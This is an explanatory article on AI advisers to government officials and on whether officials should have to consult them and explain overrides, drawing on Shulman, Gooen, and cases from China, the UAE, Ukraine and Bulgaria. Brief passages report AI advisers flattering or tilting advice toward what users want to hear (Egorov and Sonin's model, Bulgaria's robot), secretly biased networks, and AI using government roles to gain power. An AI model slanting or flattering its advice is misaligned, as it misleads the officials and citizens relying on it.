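# AI advisers in government decisions and accountability for overriding them

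## What AI advisers to officials are and what an override is

An AI adviser is an artificial intelligence system that gives a public official an analysis or a recommendation but does not make the decision. Officials in many countries already consult such systems, mostly on their own initiative. Some writers want to require officials to consult an AI adviser before important decisions and to hold them accountable when they go against the advice.

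Suppose a minister must decide whether to fund a flood barrier for a town on an estuary. The barrier would cost £200 million and last 50 years. The ministry's AI adviser uses engineers' reports and tide records to estimate that the chance of a severe flood is 1% a year. Such a flood would do £300 million of damage, so the expected damage over 50 years is £150 million (0.01 × £300 million × 50). Because this is less than the barrier would cost, the adviser recommends against funding it, but the minister funds it anyway.

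That decision is an override, meaning one that departs from the AI adviser's recommendation. A rule requiring the minister to get the adviser's view before committing the money is a consultation duty. An override record is the ministry's stored account of the advice, the decision, who made it and the reasons for departing from the advice. A minister can override advice that no rule required and nobody recorded, and this is probably the most common kind of override today.

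An override requires a recommendation. If the adviser only lists the costs and benefits of three designs, the minister has nothing to override. Some cases are harder to classify, such as when a minister funds a barrier half the recommended size or puts the decision off for two years.

It is also unclear which uses of AI count as advice. Lynch, in *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*, reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wants AI to do basic research and writing so that public servants can focus on judgement and advice. In that role AI would do clerical work rather than advise. But research and first drafts shape the judgement that follows. Helming and Marsh, in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, a set of guidelines from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, therefore say that a chatbot's output needs proper checking if its selection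 of material, framing or emphasis might influence a decision. Copying figures from documents into a table would normally not need such checking. Many real uses are borderline. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation*, describes a British government tool that sorted more than 50,000 responses about the water industry into themes in around two hours, followed by 22 hours of expert checks. Although sorting sounds clerical, the choice of themes can determine which objections a minister hears about.

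### Four arrangements

Governments could give AI advice more or less force. From weakest to strongest, the arrangements ask this of the minister with the flood barrier:

| Arrangement | Before the decision | After an override |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private optional use | The minister may ask any chatbot and need not tell anyone | Nothing |
| Official optional use | The minister may ask a system that the government supplies or approves, and must follow its rules of use | Nothing beyond the usual defence of any decision |
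| Mandatory consultation | The minister must obtain the adviser's view | Nothing; the minister may ignore the advice without comment |
| Mandatory consultation with a recorded or published override | The minister must obtain the adviser's view | The minister must give reasons, either in a file that auditors or courts can read later or in public |

Only private, optional use has spread by itself. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries in March 2025. In the seven EU countries, 65% of respondents used generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that write text or make images), while 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. In Britain, use had risen to 55%, from 22% in a 2023 survey. The respondents came from a paid online panel, which probably overstates use, and more than half worked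 in education or health care, so the survey is weak evidence about ministers. Some leaders do use AI, including Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, who told Stokel-Walker that he uses it regularly. Ministers can also get AI advice without asking for it. Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, reports that AI summarises ministers' briefings in the British government, and a minister who reads only the summary will not know what the software left out.

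In official optional use, a government endorses a tool and writes rules for it. In Ireland, these rules vary by department. According to The Irish Times' *Government departments are using AI* (2026), the enterprise department lets staff use AI for research, first drafts and decision support if they make their own value judgements and are open about any significant use. The health department bars staff from using generative AI for official work without an approved business case. The most ambitious official system so far is probably the set of 32 AI advisers that the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved in September 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*.

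An optional AI adviser does little to help when a minister doesn't want to consult it. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026), who has worked in the British government, describes ministers who arrive already sure of a policy. Sometimes they have misunderstood something, and the people around them are too junior to point it out or have nothing to gain by doing so. A duty to consult the adviser would apply to these ministers too. Such duties already exist for human advice. For example, the US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to consult an advisory committee before it sets air quality standards, as the law professor Cary Coglianese notes in The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*. But a minister under such a duty would only have to ask and wait for an answer, and could then ignore it.

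The strongest arrangement gets its force from the duty to record or publish an override, which is separable from the duty to consult. Helming and Marsh want a similar duty for staff who use chatbots by choice. One named person would keep a short note of what the chatbot contributed, what the team accepted and what it treated with scepticism, and a colleague would check the note. Publicity might also have some of the same effect without a rule. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with a podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman imagined a trustworthy AI adviser that anyone could consult. Politicians who went against it would look much worse to voters if things then went wrong, because everyone would know what the best estimate had been. That depends on voters agreeing that it was the best estimate, which is a big assumption.

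Real systems can be hard to place on this scale. Chen, in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, relayed a report by an official of China's Supreme People's Court that the court's AI system connects to the desk of every working judge, recommends laws, drafts documents and has a role in every verdict. In December 2022 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reported the court's position that AI plays only an auxiliary role and that judges remain personally accountable. Both accounts can be true, because a judge who sees a recommendation on screen in every case has in practice consulted the AI, even if entirely free to reject it.

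### Facts, forecasts and choices of value

An official can put three kinds of question to an adviser, and an override means something different for each.

Some questions are about facts, such as how many homes lie below the surge line or what the last contractor charged. If the adviser gets one wrong, somebody can look it up. Others call for forecasts, such as the 1% yearly chance of a severe flood. An error in a forecast can change the decision. The barrier becomes worth building at a yearly chance of about 1.3%, and at 2% the expected damage doubles to £300 million. It would take a long time to learn from experience which figure is right, because twenty years without a severe flood would happen about 82% of the time if the yearly chance were 1% and about 67% of the time if it were 2%.

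The recommendation also depends on choices of value, such as whether £1 of damage in a poor town should count the same as £1 in a rich one, or how much it is worth to spare people the fear of a flood. Choices like these can be hidden inside a number. For example, economists often discount future benefits, counting them for less the later they arrive. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, the expected damage over 50 years is only about £141 million even if the chance of a flood is 2%, and the adviser would still recommend against the barrier. Any such rate depends partly on a view about how much the people who will live in the town in 40 years should matter now. An adviser that applies the rate without mentioning it makes that choice for the minister.

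The legal scholar Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, calls this danger "values laundering": a moral choice passes for a technical result because a machine produced it. Helming and Marsh give the example of two chatbot answers to a question about the best way to cut traffic congestion. One recommends charging drivers, on grounds of efficiency, and the other recommends more public transport, on grounds of fairness. Both are factually defensible. Caputo proposes that on such questions AI should lay out the trade-offs, identify who wins and who loses, and leave the decision to democratic institutions. Such an adviser would make no recommendation on the value question, so officials would have nothing to override.

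Shulman, by contrast, told 80,000 Hours that many hot-button disputes people treat as matters of subjective judgement have factual answers that are difficult or expensive to get, and he expects AI to make those answers far easier to find. He is surely right about some of them. The flood barrier decision involves both facts and subjective judgement, so a bare record that "the minister overrode the advice" is not very informative. The minister may have thought the chance of a flood was nearer 2% than the adviser's 1%, possibly with evidence, or may have accepted the 1% but refused to leave the town exposed, which is not a factual disagreement.

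### High policy and casework

The flood barrier is an example of high policy, where officials make a small number of decisions, each more or less unique. In casework, they make thousands of similar decisions, as the same ministry might if 8,000 households applied for flood repair grants. Caputo places a third type, technical rulemaking, between the two. It involves few decisions, such as setting an air quality standard, but each rests on a huge scientific record.

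With 8,000 grant decisions, a researcher can take a sample, find out which were wrong and compare the error rate of officials who followed the machine with that of officials who overrode it. Nobody can do this for one barrier. Coglianese makes a similar point in The Regulatory Review, arguing that the EPA cannot validate an AI's answer this way because it basically sets just one national standard per pollutant. Where such validation is possible, Coglianese sees a legal consequence. Once an agency has shown that an AI tool does a task better than people do, deliberately refusing to use it would almost certainly be unlawful in the United States, because courts would find the refusal arbitrary. Agencies could therefore come under something close to a duty to consult AI in casework without any legislature passing one.

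Most of the evidence on overrides comes from casework, where officials handle risk scores and eligibility checks in bulk, but most of the proposals concern high policy. A caseworker has a long queue, a supervisor and perhaps ten minutes for each file, while a minister has a staff, rival sources of advice and voters to face. If caseworkers defer too readily to a machine, ministers may do the same, or they may ignore it whenever it is inconvenient. The casework studies are still the best evidence available, but their findings can't be applied to high policy without accounting for these differences.

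### How the advice comes about

The AI advisers in current proposals are mostly language models. Developers train them on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, then train them further on people's ratings of their answers and on tasks whose results a computer can check. When an official asks about the barrier, the model takes in the question and any attached documents, computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, picks one, adds it and repeats until the answer is complete. Coglianese asked ChatGPT about the US ozone standard, and it confidently recommended a cut from 70 to 60 parts per billion, with plausible reasons. In The Regulatory Review he objects that such answers draw on patterns in existing text rather than on a comparison of what each policy would do. His objection is fairer to a chatbot answering from memory than to newer systems that can search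 for documents, write a cost model of the barrier and run it before they answer. The finished recommendation may read just as smoothly in both cases, so an official has to ask to see the working.

Earlier kinds of machine advice were easier to check. For the "expert systems" of the 1980s, engineers interviewed specialists and turned their knowledge into if-then rules, so a flood program might have rejected any site with fewer than 500 homes and a yearly risk under 1%. The program could list the rules it had applied, but it was useless on questions the rules did not cover. A statistical risk score comes from a formula that analysts fit to past cases. The formula turns a fixed set of inputs into a number, such as the chance that a grant claim is fraudulent, and analysts can check whether about one in five of the claims scored at 20% were fraudulent. A language model looks like an adviser because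 it will take on almost any question and give reasons. But those reasons are also generated text and may not match the computation behind the recommendation, and Helming and Marsh warn that small changes in a prompt can substantially change the framing of the answer. An official who overrides a rule-based program can therefore point to the bad rule, while one who overrides a language model is rejecting text that might have been different if the question had been worded differently.

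People who write about AI advice in government hold three broad positions. Some think officials should have to consult an AI adviser on important decisions and explain their overrides. Others want good AI advice to be available to every official, with no penalty for ignoring it. A third group would give it no official standing. They disagree on five points: whether an AI adviser will avoid telling leaders what they want to hear, whether its advice is good enough to deserve a response, how recording overrides affects officials' judgement, who is accountable for the result, and whether a government could run a system of required consultation and explanation.

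## The case for expecting officials to consult AI and explain overrides

Carl Shulman made the most developed argument for holding officials to AI advice, in an interview with 80,000 Hours in July 2024. He describes a social norm rather than a legal duty to consult AI. He expects AI advice to become so reliable, and so easy for everyone to look up, that a minister who went against it would look bad to voters, much as journalists look bad when they invent a source.

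### From checkable questions to political ones

The argument begins with questions whose answers people can check. A developer can take a model whose training data stop in 2021, ask it what happened in 2022, score the answers, and train the model to score better. Questions about individuals provide plenty of practice, because what happens to one worker next year has little to do with what happens to most others, so a million workers give nearly a million separate tests. Recessions provide very little, because there is only one history. If a developer corrects a model for missing the 2008 recession, the correction also reveals something about later unemployment, which can then no longer serve as a fair test. Shulman would therefore train the model mostly on the plentiful questions and use the big historical ones to check it.

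Many political questions never get a clear answer, though, and a good record on employment data doesn't show that a model is right about school closures. For these questions, Shulman wants AI to follow rules of reasoning, such as stating a hypothesis before looking at the data, or asking whether an argument would still persuade if the political sides changed places. Researchers would look for rules that lead to right answers on questions people have already settled. The set of rules has to be small, because a long enough list could dictate the conclusions. Researchers would then train an AI to convince them of falsehoods while obeying the rules. If even that AI failed, people could have some confidence in a rule-abiding answer about school closures. This is probably the shakiest step, since the test is better at catching lies than honest mistakes, and an AI that shared a false assumption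 with its testers could obey every rule and still be wrong.

Voters and ministers can't check any of this themselves, so Shulman relies on political rivals to do it. Computer scientists on the left and right would each train a model to predict accurately, then use interpretability techniques (methods for examining what a network represents internally) to find out what it treats as true. Shulman expects the models to give the same answers, just as scientists of every religion agree on roughly when the dinosaurs lived. Busy voters won't find the many small choices a biased analyst can slant in a long report, but they can notice when the other side's model agrees with their own.

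Agreement among AI systems is only good evidence if they reached it separately. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* describes how observers worked out the formula behind the tariffs that the Trump administration presented in April 2025. Several chatbots gave the same formula when people asked them how to solve trade deficits. It is only an inference that officials got it from a chatbot, but the formula the chatbots agreed on put high tariffs on some extremely poor countries that rarely buy American goods. Chatbots are trained on much the same text, so they can make the same mistakes. Shulman's models would be trained for predictive accuracy, which should help, but they would still learn about the world from overlapping sources.

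Finally, Shulman says that if the best estimate is that a claim is 70% likely to be true, people who find it convenient will act as though it were certain, and their opponents will act as though it were false. For now, it is hard to show that either side is being unreasonable. Once anyone can look up the estimate, both sides have to explain why they depart from it. Shulman compares this to journalism, where reporters seldom invent sources, because that is easy to catch, but often mislead by choosing which true facts to report. He thinks trusted AI would make selective reporting nearly as easy to catch as invented sources.

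The podcast's publicity for the interview likened ignoring AI advice to fabricating a balance sheet. Shulman's own comparisons were with invented sources and arithmetic errors, and he applied the arithmetic one to people who lie about what honest AI systems conclude, which is different from ignoring their advice. The balance sheet analogy fits a minister who announces that the yearly chance of a flood is 5% when every system estimates 1% and who has no evidence for the higher figure, but a minister who accepts the 1% and builds the barrier anyway has said nothing false. A record showing only that the advice was overridden wouldn't distinguish the two cases, and this seems a better argument for making officials explain overrides than the comparison with fraud.

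### The COVID-19 example

Shulman illustrates this with his account of the COVID-19 pandemic, starting with prevention. He puts the damage at more than $10 trillion and thinks it would have been worth spending tens of billions of dollars a year, perhaps $100 billion, to prevent a pandemic. He doesn't give a probability, but if a pandemic on that scale has a 1% chance of starting each year, the expected loss is about $100 billion a year. Spending $100 billion a year would be worthwhile only if it removed nearly all the risk. At a 3% chance, removing a third of the risk would be enough.

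When the first cases appeared, local officials in Wuhan may have held back reports because a panic could have hurt their careers. Shulman imagines that each of them had an AI adviser that recommended whatever was best for the whole country, which would have meant raising the alarm. An official who raised it and turned out to be wrong could have pointed to the advice. National leaders would also have had AI advisers, which could have read local newspapers and hospital reports and forecast how much an outbreak would harm the ruling party.

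The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped others from testing for the virus while it developed its own test, which it botched. Shulman's AI adviser would have shown the president how the delay threatened his re-election, and he would have overruled the agency.

Vaccine purchases are another example. Shulman thinks Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid to mass-produce vaccines before trials had shown that they worked, deserved at least ten times more money. European governments haggled over the price and lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. He thinks this happened because a government looks foolish if it buys a vaccine that fails, while hardly anyone blames it for a vaccine that arrives a few months late. With public AI advice, a government that bought early could cite the advice if the vaccine failed, and a government that held back would have to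 explain why it had ignored what everyone knew was the best estimate.

So AI advice protects officials who follow it and exposes those who depart from it. Both effects push officials to follow the advice whether or not it is good, so their value depends on its quality. If the adviser in Wuhan had judged the first cases to be ordinary pneumonia, the official who kept quiet would have had the same protection.

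The exposure is also weaker than the vaccine example suggests, because something has to go visibly wrong while the official is still around to take the blame. Suppose the AI adviser puts the yearly chance of a severe flood at 2% and recommends building a barrier, and the minister refuses. The chance of a severe flood in the next five years is just under 10%, so about nine times out of ten the minister will reach the next election without being blamed. A requirement to write down reasons on the day of the decision would apply whether or not a flood came. Shulman's norm would therefore probably need something like an override record to work on rare disasters, including pandemics.

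The testing example doesn't depend on either incentive. The president in it gets good private advice about his own re-election and acts on it, which he would presumably want to do even without a norm. That part of the story supports giving leaders better advisers, but it doesn't show that anyone should have to justify ignoring them.

### Wiblin's objections

One of Rob Wiblin's objections in the interview was that no amount of intelligence can answer some social questions until somebody runs the experiment. Shulman replied that some people already forecast such things better than others, so there must be something to know, and that people understand disease and the economy better than they did 200 years ago. The reply is sound, and it suggests that AI can beat the advice ministers get now, which is a good reason to consult it. But it doesn't show that the AI usually beats a minister who knows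 something particular about the case, and one would have to believe that to treat an override as a lapse. Shulman concedes that even a superintelligent economist would do far worse with one world economy to learn from than with billions of planets to study.

Wiblin also doubted that people would trust the system, since many believe absurd things now despite good evidence. Shulman answered that it could work without most people's trust. He said top leaders can have an AI that their own allies built or audited, and they have an interest in results. If even 5% of voters took AI assessments seriously and switched parties accordingly, he argued, the effect could be enormous.

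He is only half right about leaders. They would trust an AI that their allies built, but such an AI may be the least likely to tell them they are wrong. Egorov and Sonin's *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* models an AI whose objective combines accuracy with how well off its user feels, so it tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who expect this can correct for the predictable tilt but still learn less, while users who don't expect it mistake agreement for information. The newsletter article *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* reports that AI systems made poor voting recommendations to left-wing voters in Japan, partly because of the sources the models read. Better models and sources could fix that. Until then, ministers can dismiss an AI's criticism as biased, and they will sometimes be right.

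The hardest objection was that politics is about power, so an opposition party that wanted the government to fail could ask its own AI how to slow the vaccine down. Shulman replied that most people would find this horrible, and that such sabotage helps the party only when voters blame the wrong side, a mistake that AI could help them avoid. But this works only if enough voters consult an AI and believe it, so it is no stronger than his reply about trust. His COVID-19 story also avoids the problem, because the president's wish for re-election happened to coincide with the public's interest in a fast vaccine. An AI adviser that helps officials achieve their goals will help with the bad ones too, and Shulman doesn't have a good answer to that.

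### Advisers that confirm a regime's beliefs

Shulman himself also worries that people might accept an AI that helped them keep their faith or their politics. Few would buy a service that openly promised to lie to them, but many like news that flatters their side. Governments could go further. He imagines a ruling party that scores its officials for loyalty and uses AI to raise the scores. Officials would come to believe whatever the party line was that year, and eventually so would the people choosing the next leaders. He suggests that clerics in Iran might notice that some AIs weaken people's faith while others strengthen it, and require everyone, including themselves, to use the second kind.

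When Wiblin asked what anyone could do about this, Shulman suggested research that might help authoritarian leaders avoid fooling themselves. He also suggested that AI companies refuse to sell their most powerful models to governments that would use them this way, though he acknowledged that those governments could get around a refusal by using models that anyone can download. His best guess is still that AI will bring people much closer to agreement on facts.

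Shulman's case for the norm assumes that rival groups can each build and audit their own AI. Where a ruling party controls the adviser instead, a duty to consult would increase the party's power over officials. They would all have to ask for the party line before acting, and the override records would amount to a list of dissenters.

### Requiring AI where misconduct is likeliest

Shulman waits for a norm to develop, but Ozzie Gooen's *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* (2024) suggests a requirement. Organisations would make teams rely on designated AI decision-support systems, at least in the situations where deception or misconduct is most likely. Gooen argues that it is hard to keep a group of people honest. For a team of 20 to have a 99.99% chance that nobody takes a bribe or deliberately deceives, each member, acting independently, would need to have less than a 1 in 200,000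 chance of misbehaving, and no ordinary supervision achieves that. Officials would never accept constant monitoring, but people can test an AI system as often as they like. Gooen would start with AI companies. A government would let them build more powerful systems only if they met very strict standards of integrity, which would push them to invent the tools.

Gooen answers three objections in the post, and readers raised others in the comments. The first is that AI in government could help AI take power. Gooen would use weak, restricted systems that can flag misconduct but have no executive powers, and thinks a truly dangerous AI might gain power wherever people first deployed it. The second is that AI would make government too complicated to understand. Gooen accepts some extra complexity but expects AI to be steadier than individual leaders with unchecked biases. The third is that officials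 would trust the tools too much. Gooen mostly concedes this, calls for honesty about the tools' limits and says only evidence can settle whether the benefits outweigh the harm.

One commenter argued that the obstacle is political, since many organisations won't even put probabilities on their forecasts, though doing so requires no AI. Gooen agreed that change would take outside pressure, such as regulation. Another pointed out that leaders currently need thousands of officials to carry out their policies, which stops some terrible ideas. Gooen replied that the systems were meant to augment these officials, not replace them, and might even increase their number. A third said that officials need to tell small lies to broker deals, and that an AI that exposed a white lie could wreck an international agreement. Gooen would choose carefully where to apply the systems but would also like to see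 much less lying.

The most damaging comment was that a corrupt official could justify decisions by pointing to a "fair algorithm". Someone could train a neural network to favour one outcome slightly, and nobody would find the bias by reading its billions of parameters. In response, Gooen proposes having language models write ordinary code that people can inspect, and trusting a decision most when a person and an AI both recommend it. Inspectable code would work where officials can write down the rules, as with eligibility for flood repair grants, but it wouldn't help much with open-ended advice about whether to build a barrier. The proposal also targets the places where misconduct is most likely, and insiders there have the most reason to interfere with the choice of system.

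### Letting AI decide

Some people go further and think AI should take some political decisions itself, since it seems odd to let ministers overrule an AI if it judges better than they do. Rost (2026) tests a version of this view, in which a superintelligent AI has authority within fixed bounds, against six conditions: legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility (people can correct the AI), non-domination (nobody is subject to a power they cannot check), subsidiarity (decisions stay at the most local level that can handle them) and the resilience of institutions. Rost finds structural failures on four of the six.

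A duty to consult AI avoids some of these problems because a person can still refuse the advice. But the difference shrinks as the penalty for refusing grows. If an override would reliably end a minister's career, the AI is making the decision and the minister's approval is a formality. Supporters of Shulman's norm should therefore want it to be fairly mild, so that ministers still override the advice sometimes and give a reason when they do.

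### Nobody has drafted the rule

No one appears to have published a full consult-and-record rule for ministers or heads of government. Shulman describes a norm, and Gooen mentions the requirement in one sentence. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, much of the 2026 legal debate in the United States has instead concerned limits on the government's own use of AI, such as whether the military may use language models in lethal autonomous weapons.

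The closest existing arrangement to a duty to consult AI and explain overrides applies to judges in China. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) reports that Chinese judges must search for similar cases before they rule, and that an algorithm selects the cases. In some courts, software warns judges when a draft departs from earlier rulings, and they must justify the departure to the court's leadership before proceeding. Luo thinks this creates a presumption against independent reasoning, with judges starting from the recommended outcome and looking for precedents to support it. Internal court authorities often define what counts as a similar case. One provincial high court described the change as moving from people watching people to algorithms watching people. The top court's official position, stated in 2022, is that AI plays only an auxiliary role.

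Luo's account is a reason to be careful about who receives the explanation, because these judges explain themselves to the people who control their careers, while Shulman's ministers would explain themselves to the public. China's courts also do casework, so the arrangement may not suit one-off decisions such as the flood barrier.

Parts of a rule for ministers already exist. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Accountability*, guidance for Australian government bodies, prompts them to consider what records they will keep of a decision-maker's reasoning and whether that person can override the AI. It covers systems that an agency has chosen to use, so it doesn't create a duty to consult one. A drafter could model that duty on a law about human experts. In Northern Ireland's climate legislation, the section headed *Requirement to obtain advice about proposals to make regulations* requires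 a government department to ask the Committee on Climate Change for advice before making certain regulations. The department must set a reasonable deadline and take the advice into account. The committee must give reasons for its advice, and the department must publish the advice.

If an AI adviser replaced the committee, this would be most of a consultation duty. The drafter would have to require officials to explain overrides, as some laws already do when officials reject human experts' advice. The drafter would also have to name the AI system and say who writes the question, neither of which matters much with a standing committee of experts. A committee can tell a department that it has asked the wrong question. An AI adviser might do that too, but a minister could reword the question until the recommendation changed and publish only the last answer.

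## The case for AI advice that officials are free to ignore

Most governments that have given AI an advisory role leave decisions to people and don't require officials to explain why they disagree with the system. The principle is much older than AI in Britain, where civil servants advise and ministers decide and answer to Parliament for the result. British tools such as the one that sorts consultation responses help civil servants with their work and leave the decisions to ministers.

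The case for this arrangement rests partly on political responsibility and partly on how little anyone knows yet about the quality of the advice.

### Keeping one person responsible

If a minister funds a flood barrier against an AI adviser's recommendation and wastes £200 million, voters know whom to blame. Now suppose ministers must justify every override, and one follows the AI's advice to refuse the barrier. If the town floods, the minister can tell residents that the AI recommended refusing and that overriding it would have required a special explanation. Shulman counts this protection as an advantage, but for anyone who cares mainly about political responsibility it is a drawback, because residents can't vote an AI system out of office.

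Albania went beyond AI advice in September 2025, when it appointed an AI system called Diella to its cabinet to manage public procurement and fight corruption in tenders. *Is 2026 the year machines start to take the top roles*, an article from the British innovation foundation Nesta, describes Diella's executive power as symbolic. It also raises the question of whether the programmer, the operator or the government would be responsible if an AI minister disqualified a local business from a tender. Diella manages procurement and has no advisory role, so it isn't an AI adviser. When an AI only advises, the minister is clearly responsible, and supporters of optional advice want to preserve that clarity.

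This argument is stronger against penalizing officials for overrides than against asking them to explain. The Northern Irish department that must publish its climate committee's advice is still responsible for its own regulations. Responsibility starts to shift only when the penalty for an override is severe, and asking for two sentences of reasons is hardly a severe penalty.

### Trying the adviser out first

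A government that makes officials answer to an AI adviser before it knows whether the advice is good is carrying out a large reform without a pilot. Gilbert gives a British example of this going badly. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice split the probation service in two and, without a pilot, handed low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies on payment-by-results contracts. Reoffending figures take two years to arrive, and nobody could trace them to a particular company, so the ministry couldn't properly measure the results it was paying for. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but those who did committed 22% more offences each. Ending the contracts early cost taxpayers a further £467 million.

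Advice on one-off decisions such as the flood barrier is even harder to measure. While the adviser is optional, a minister can try it on questions the department has already settled, compare its answers with the civil servants', and drop it if it does badly. Voluntary use also produces a little evidence. If ministers stop consulting the adviser after three months, it probably isn't helping them, though they may just dislike its advice. Under a consultation duty they would all keep asking, and nobody could tell which of them found it useful.

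Making AI advice optional lets a government learn how good the advice is, but only if it keeps a log. If a ministry makes a dozen big decisions this year and nobody stores the recommendations, nobody will be able to tell in ten years whether the ministers who ignored the adviser did better than those who followed it. The log could record the question, the recommendation and the decision without requiring the minister to give reasons. No government that has launched an AI adviser seems to have announced such a log.

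### Ukraine's impact reports

The simplest reason for giving AI advice no force is that the system still makes too many mistakes, as Ukraine's scheme illustrates. The Ministry of Digital Transformation is testing software that reads government decisions and produces a table on each. According to *Майбутнє без помилок* ("A future without mistakes"), a 24tv.ua article that draws on an interview with the acting minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, the table identifies who gains from the decision, which could be the state, a financial or industrial group, or one particular company. It also rates the effects on citizens and on businesses separately as positive, neutral or negative. The ministry accepts that nobody can fully rely on the results yet, and its principle is that a person always makes the final decision.

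The ministry eventually plans to expand the trial so that an AI-written brief accompanies every bill in parliament and every cabinet decision. The prime minister and the speaker of parliament would receive the brief before final approval. The ministry expects the forecasts to improve as a reform of official statistics speeds up data processing, which used to take up to two weeks after a request. The article also suggests that officials could ask models to propose whole budgets, such as one that produces 2% growth, protects military spending and raises soldiers' pay.

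Suppose the software assesses 1,000 decisions a year and names the wrong beneficiary in 3% of them, producing 30 false hints of corruption. If the government had to publish and answer each brief, ministers and the companies involved would spend a lot of time on scandals that never happened. If the brief goes privately to the prime minister, staff can check it first. This is a strong argument for keeping the briefs optional now, but it gets weaker as the error rate falls.

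Most of these briefs wouldn't contain a recommendation, so a prime minister who approved a decision the software rated as bad for citizens wouldn't be overriding anything. This is close to what Caputo wants from AI on questions of value.

The ministry also hopes the software will expose hidden interests and corruption, but the officials with the most to hide would most welcome permission to ignore it. Sending the brief to the speaker as well helps a little, because a second reader might ask an awkward question, though the speaker and the prime minister often belong to the same majority.

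### The Emirati cabinet's AI advisers

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in giving AI a formal place in cabinet government. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would be an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*, it would analyse decisions in real time and give technical advice. It would also join the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, as a non-voting member according to an opinion piece in The National (2025).

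The system was to advise the Ministerial Development Council too. In April 2026 the prime minister renamed this body the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. It reviews policies and draft laws from across the federal government and makes recommendations to the Cabinet, as WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* (2026) explains. (WAM is the state news agency.)

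On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 specialised AI advisers that serves both the Cabinet and the council. The official statement from Dubai Media Office doesn't mention the National Artificial Intelligence System, so it is unclear whether the new advisers replace that system or are the same system renamed. For each subject that comes before the Cabinet, the advisers assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects, compare the proposal with practice abroad and with national priorities, and make recommendations. The technology site tbreak (2026), citing earlier press coverage, adds that they link each new subject to past Cabinet decisions. Sheikh Mohammed said they would work with ministers 24 hours a day to follow up on decisions and their implementation.

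Sami Abdelnour, an AI expert, told the Emirati news site 24.ae how a system of 32 AI advisers could divide the work (*32 مساعداً للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم صناعة القرار الحكومي في الإمارات*, 2026). One adviser might study a policy's cost to the budget while others study its effects on the labour market, families or emissions. Working at the same time would be faster than passing a file from one team to the next, as happens now. But ministers wouldn't get 32 independent opinions if all the advisers run on the same model. The advisers also draw their recommendations from an approved set of inputs and sources, so whoever approves the set has some control over the advice.

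The advice seems to be optional only in that ministers can reject it. The advisers assess every subject on the agenda, so a minister proposing a flood barrier would get an assessment even without wanting one. The Cabinet also approved a system for issuing its decisions, supported by the Cabinet AI Advisor and by agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks on its own. The stated aims are continuity and speed. The statement doesn't explain what the AI will do. The AI might only format and circulate decisions that ministers have already taken. If it also drafts decisions for them to approve, the same system would write both the recommendation and the text that adopts it, and a minister who disagreed would have to stop the draft.

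In WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026), Mohammed Alketbi, a specialist in agentic AI, stressed that the technology would not replace ministers' judgement or accountability. Another Emirati expert, Sultan AlRaeesi, wanted clear frameworks for transparency, validation and accountability to accompany AI's growing role in policy. AlRaeesi spoke nine days after the launch, so these frameworks were probably unfinished or not public.

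No rule about overriding or publishing the advice seems to have appeared since. The September statement makes confidentiality one of the system's core principles, which suggests that publication is unlikely. On 25 November the Cabinet approved a strategy for agentic AI across the federal government. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) lists its targets, which include moving 50% of government operations and services to models supported by agentic AI, training 80,000 employees and at least halving the time it takes to develop strategies. None of the targets concerns what happens when a minister and the adviser disagree.

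Ministers do face pressure to use AI, however. When Sheikh Mohammed set the 50% goal in April, he said that for two years the government would assess ministers on how well and how fast they adopted the change and on their mastery of AI tools, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. This doesn't oblige anyone to follow the Cabinet AI Advisor, but a minister who wants a good assessment has to be seen using AI, and quoting the advisor's recommendation with approval is an easy way to do that. Overriding the recommendation with a good argument would show just as much mastery, but it would help the minister's assessment only if someone noticed.

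### Bulgaria's council of robots

At a technology conference in Sofia in June 2026, Bulgaria's minister of innovation and digital transformation, Ivan Vasilev, asked a humanoid robot named Robert to be his adviser. Robert became the first member of an informal council made up entirely of AI systems. *Minister of Innovation and Digital Transformation Establishes a Council of Robots* (2026), from the public broadcaster BNT, reports that the council has no power to make decisions and will add long-term views to the work of the ministry's human experts. Vasilev defended the council as an experiment and asked who would try new technologies if the innovation ministry didn't.

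According to *Роботи ще дават идеи и съвети на министъра на иновациите* (2026), the ministry also made the bolder claim that the council gives the state a voice that never tires, lobbies for nobody and has no reason to keep quiet about awkward questions. If that were true, an optional AI adviser would already fix much of what is wrong with human advice, and nobody would need a rule about overriding it.

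Robert's acceptance speech was a discouraging start. In BNT's version, the robot complimented Vasilev, telling him that his leadership made his position "more important than ever", and then promoted robots, calling AI and robotics a once-in-a-century opportunity for Bulgaria. One staged exchange, which someone may well have scripted, is hardly evidence of how the council will behave. But people choose each system, write its instructions and decide whether its answers leave the ministry, and the claim that an AI adviser has no reason to keep quiet ignores them.

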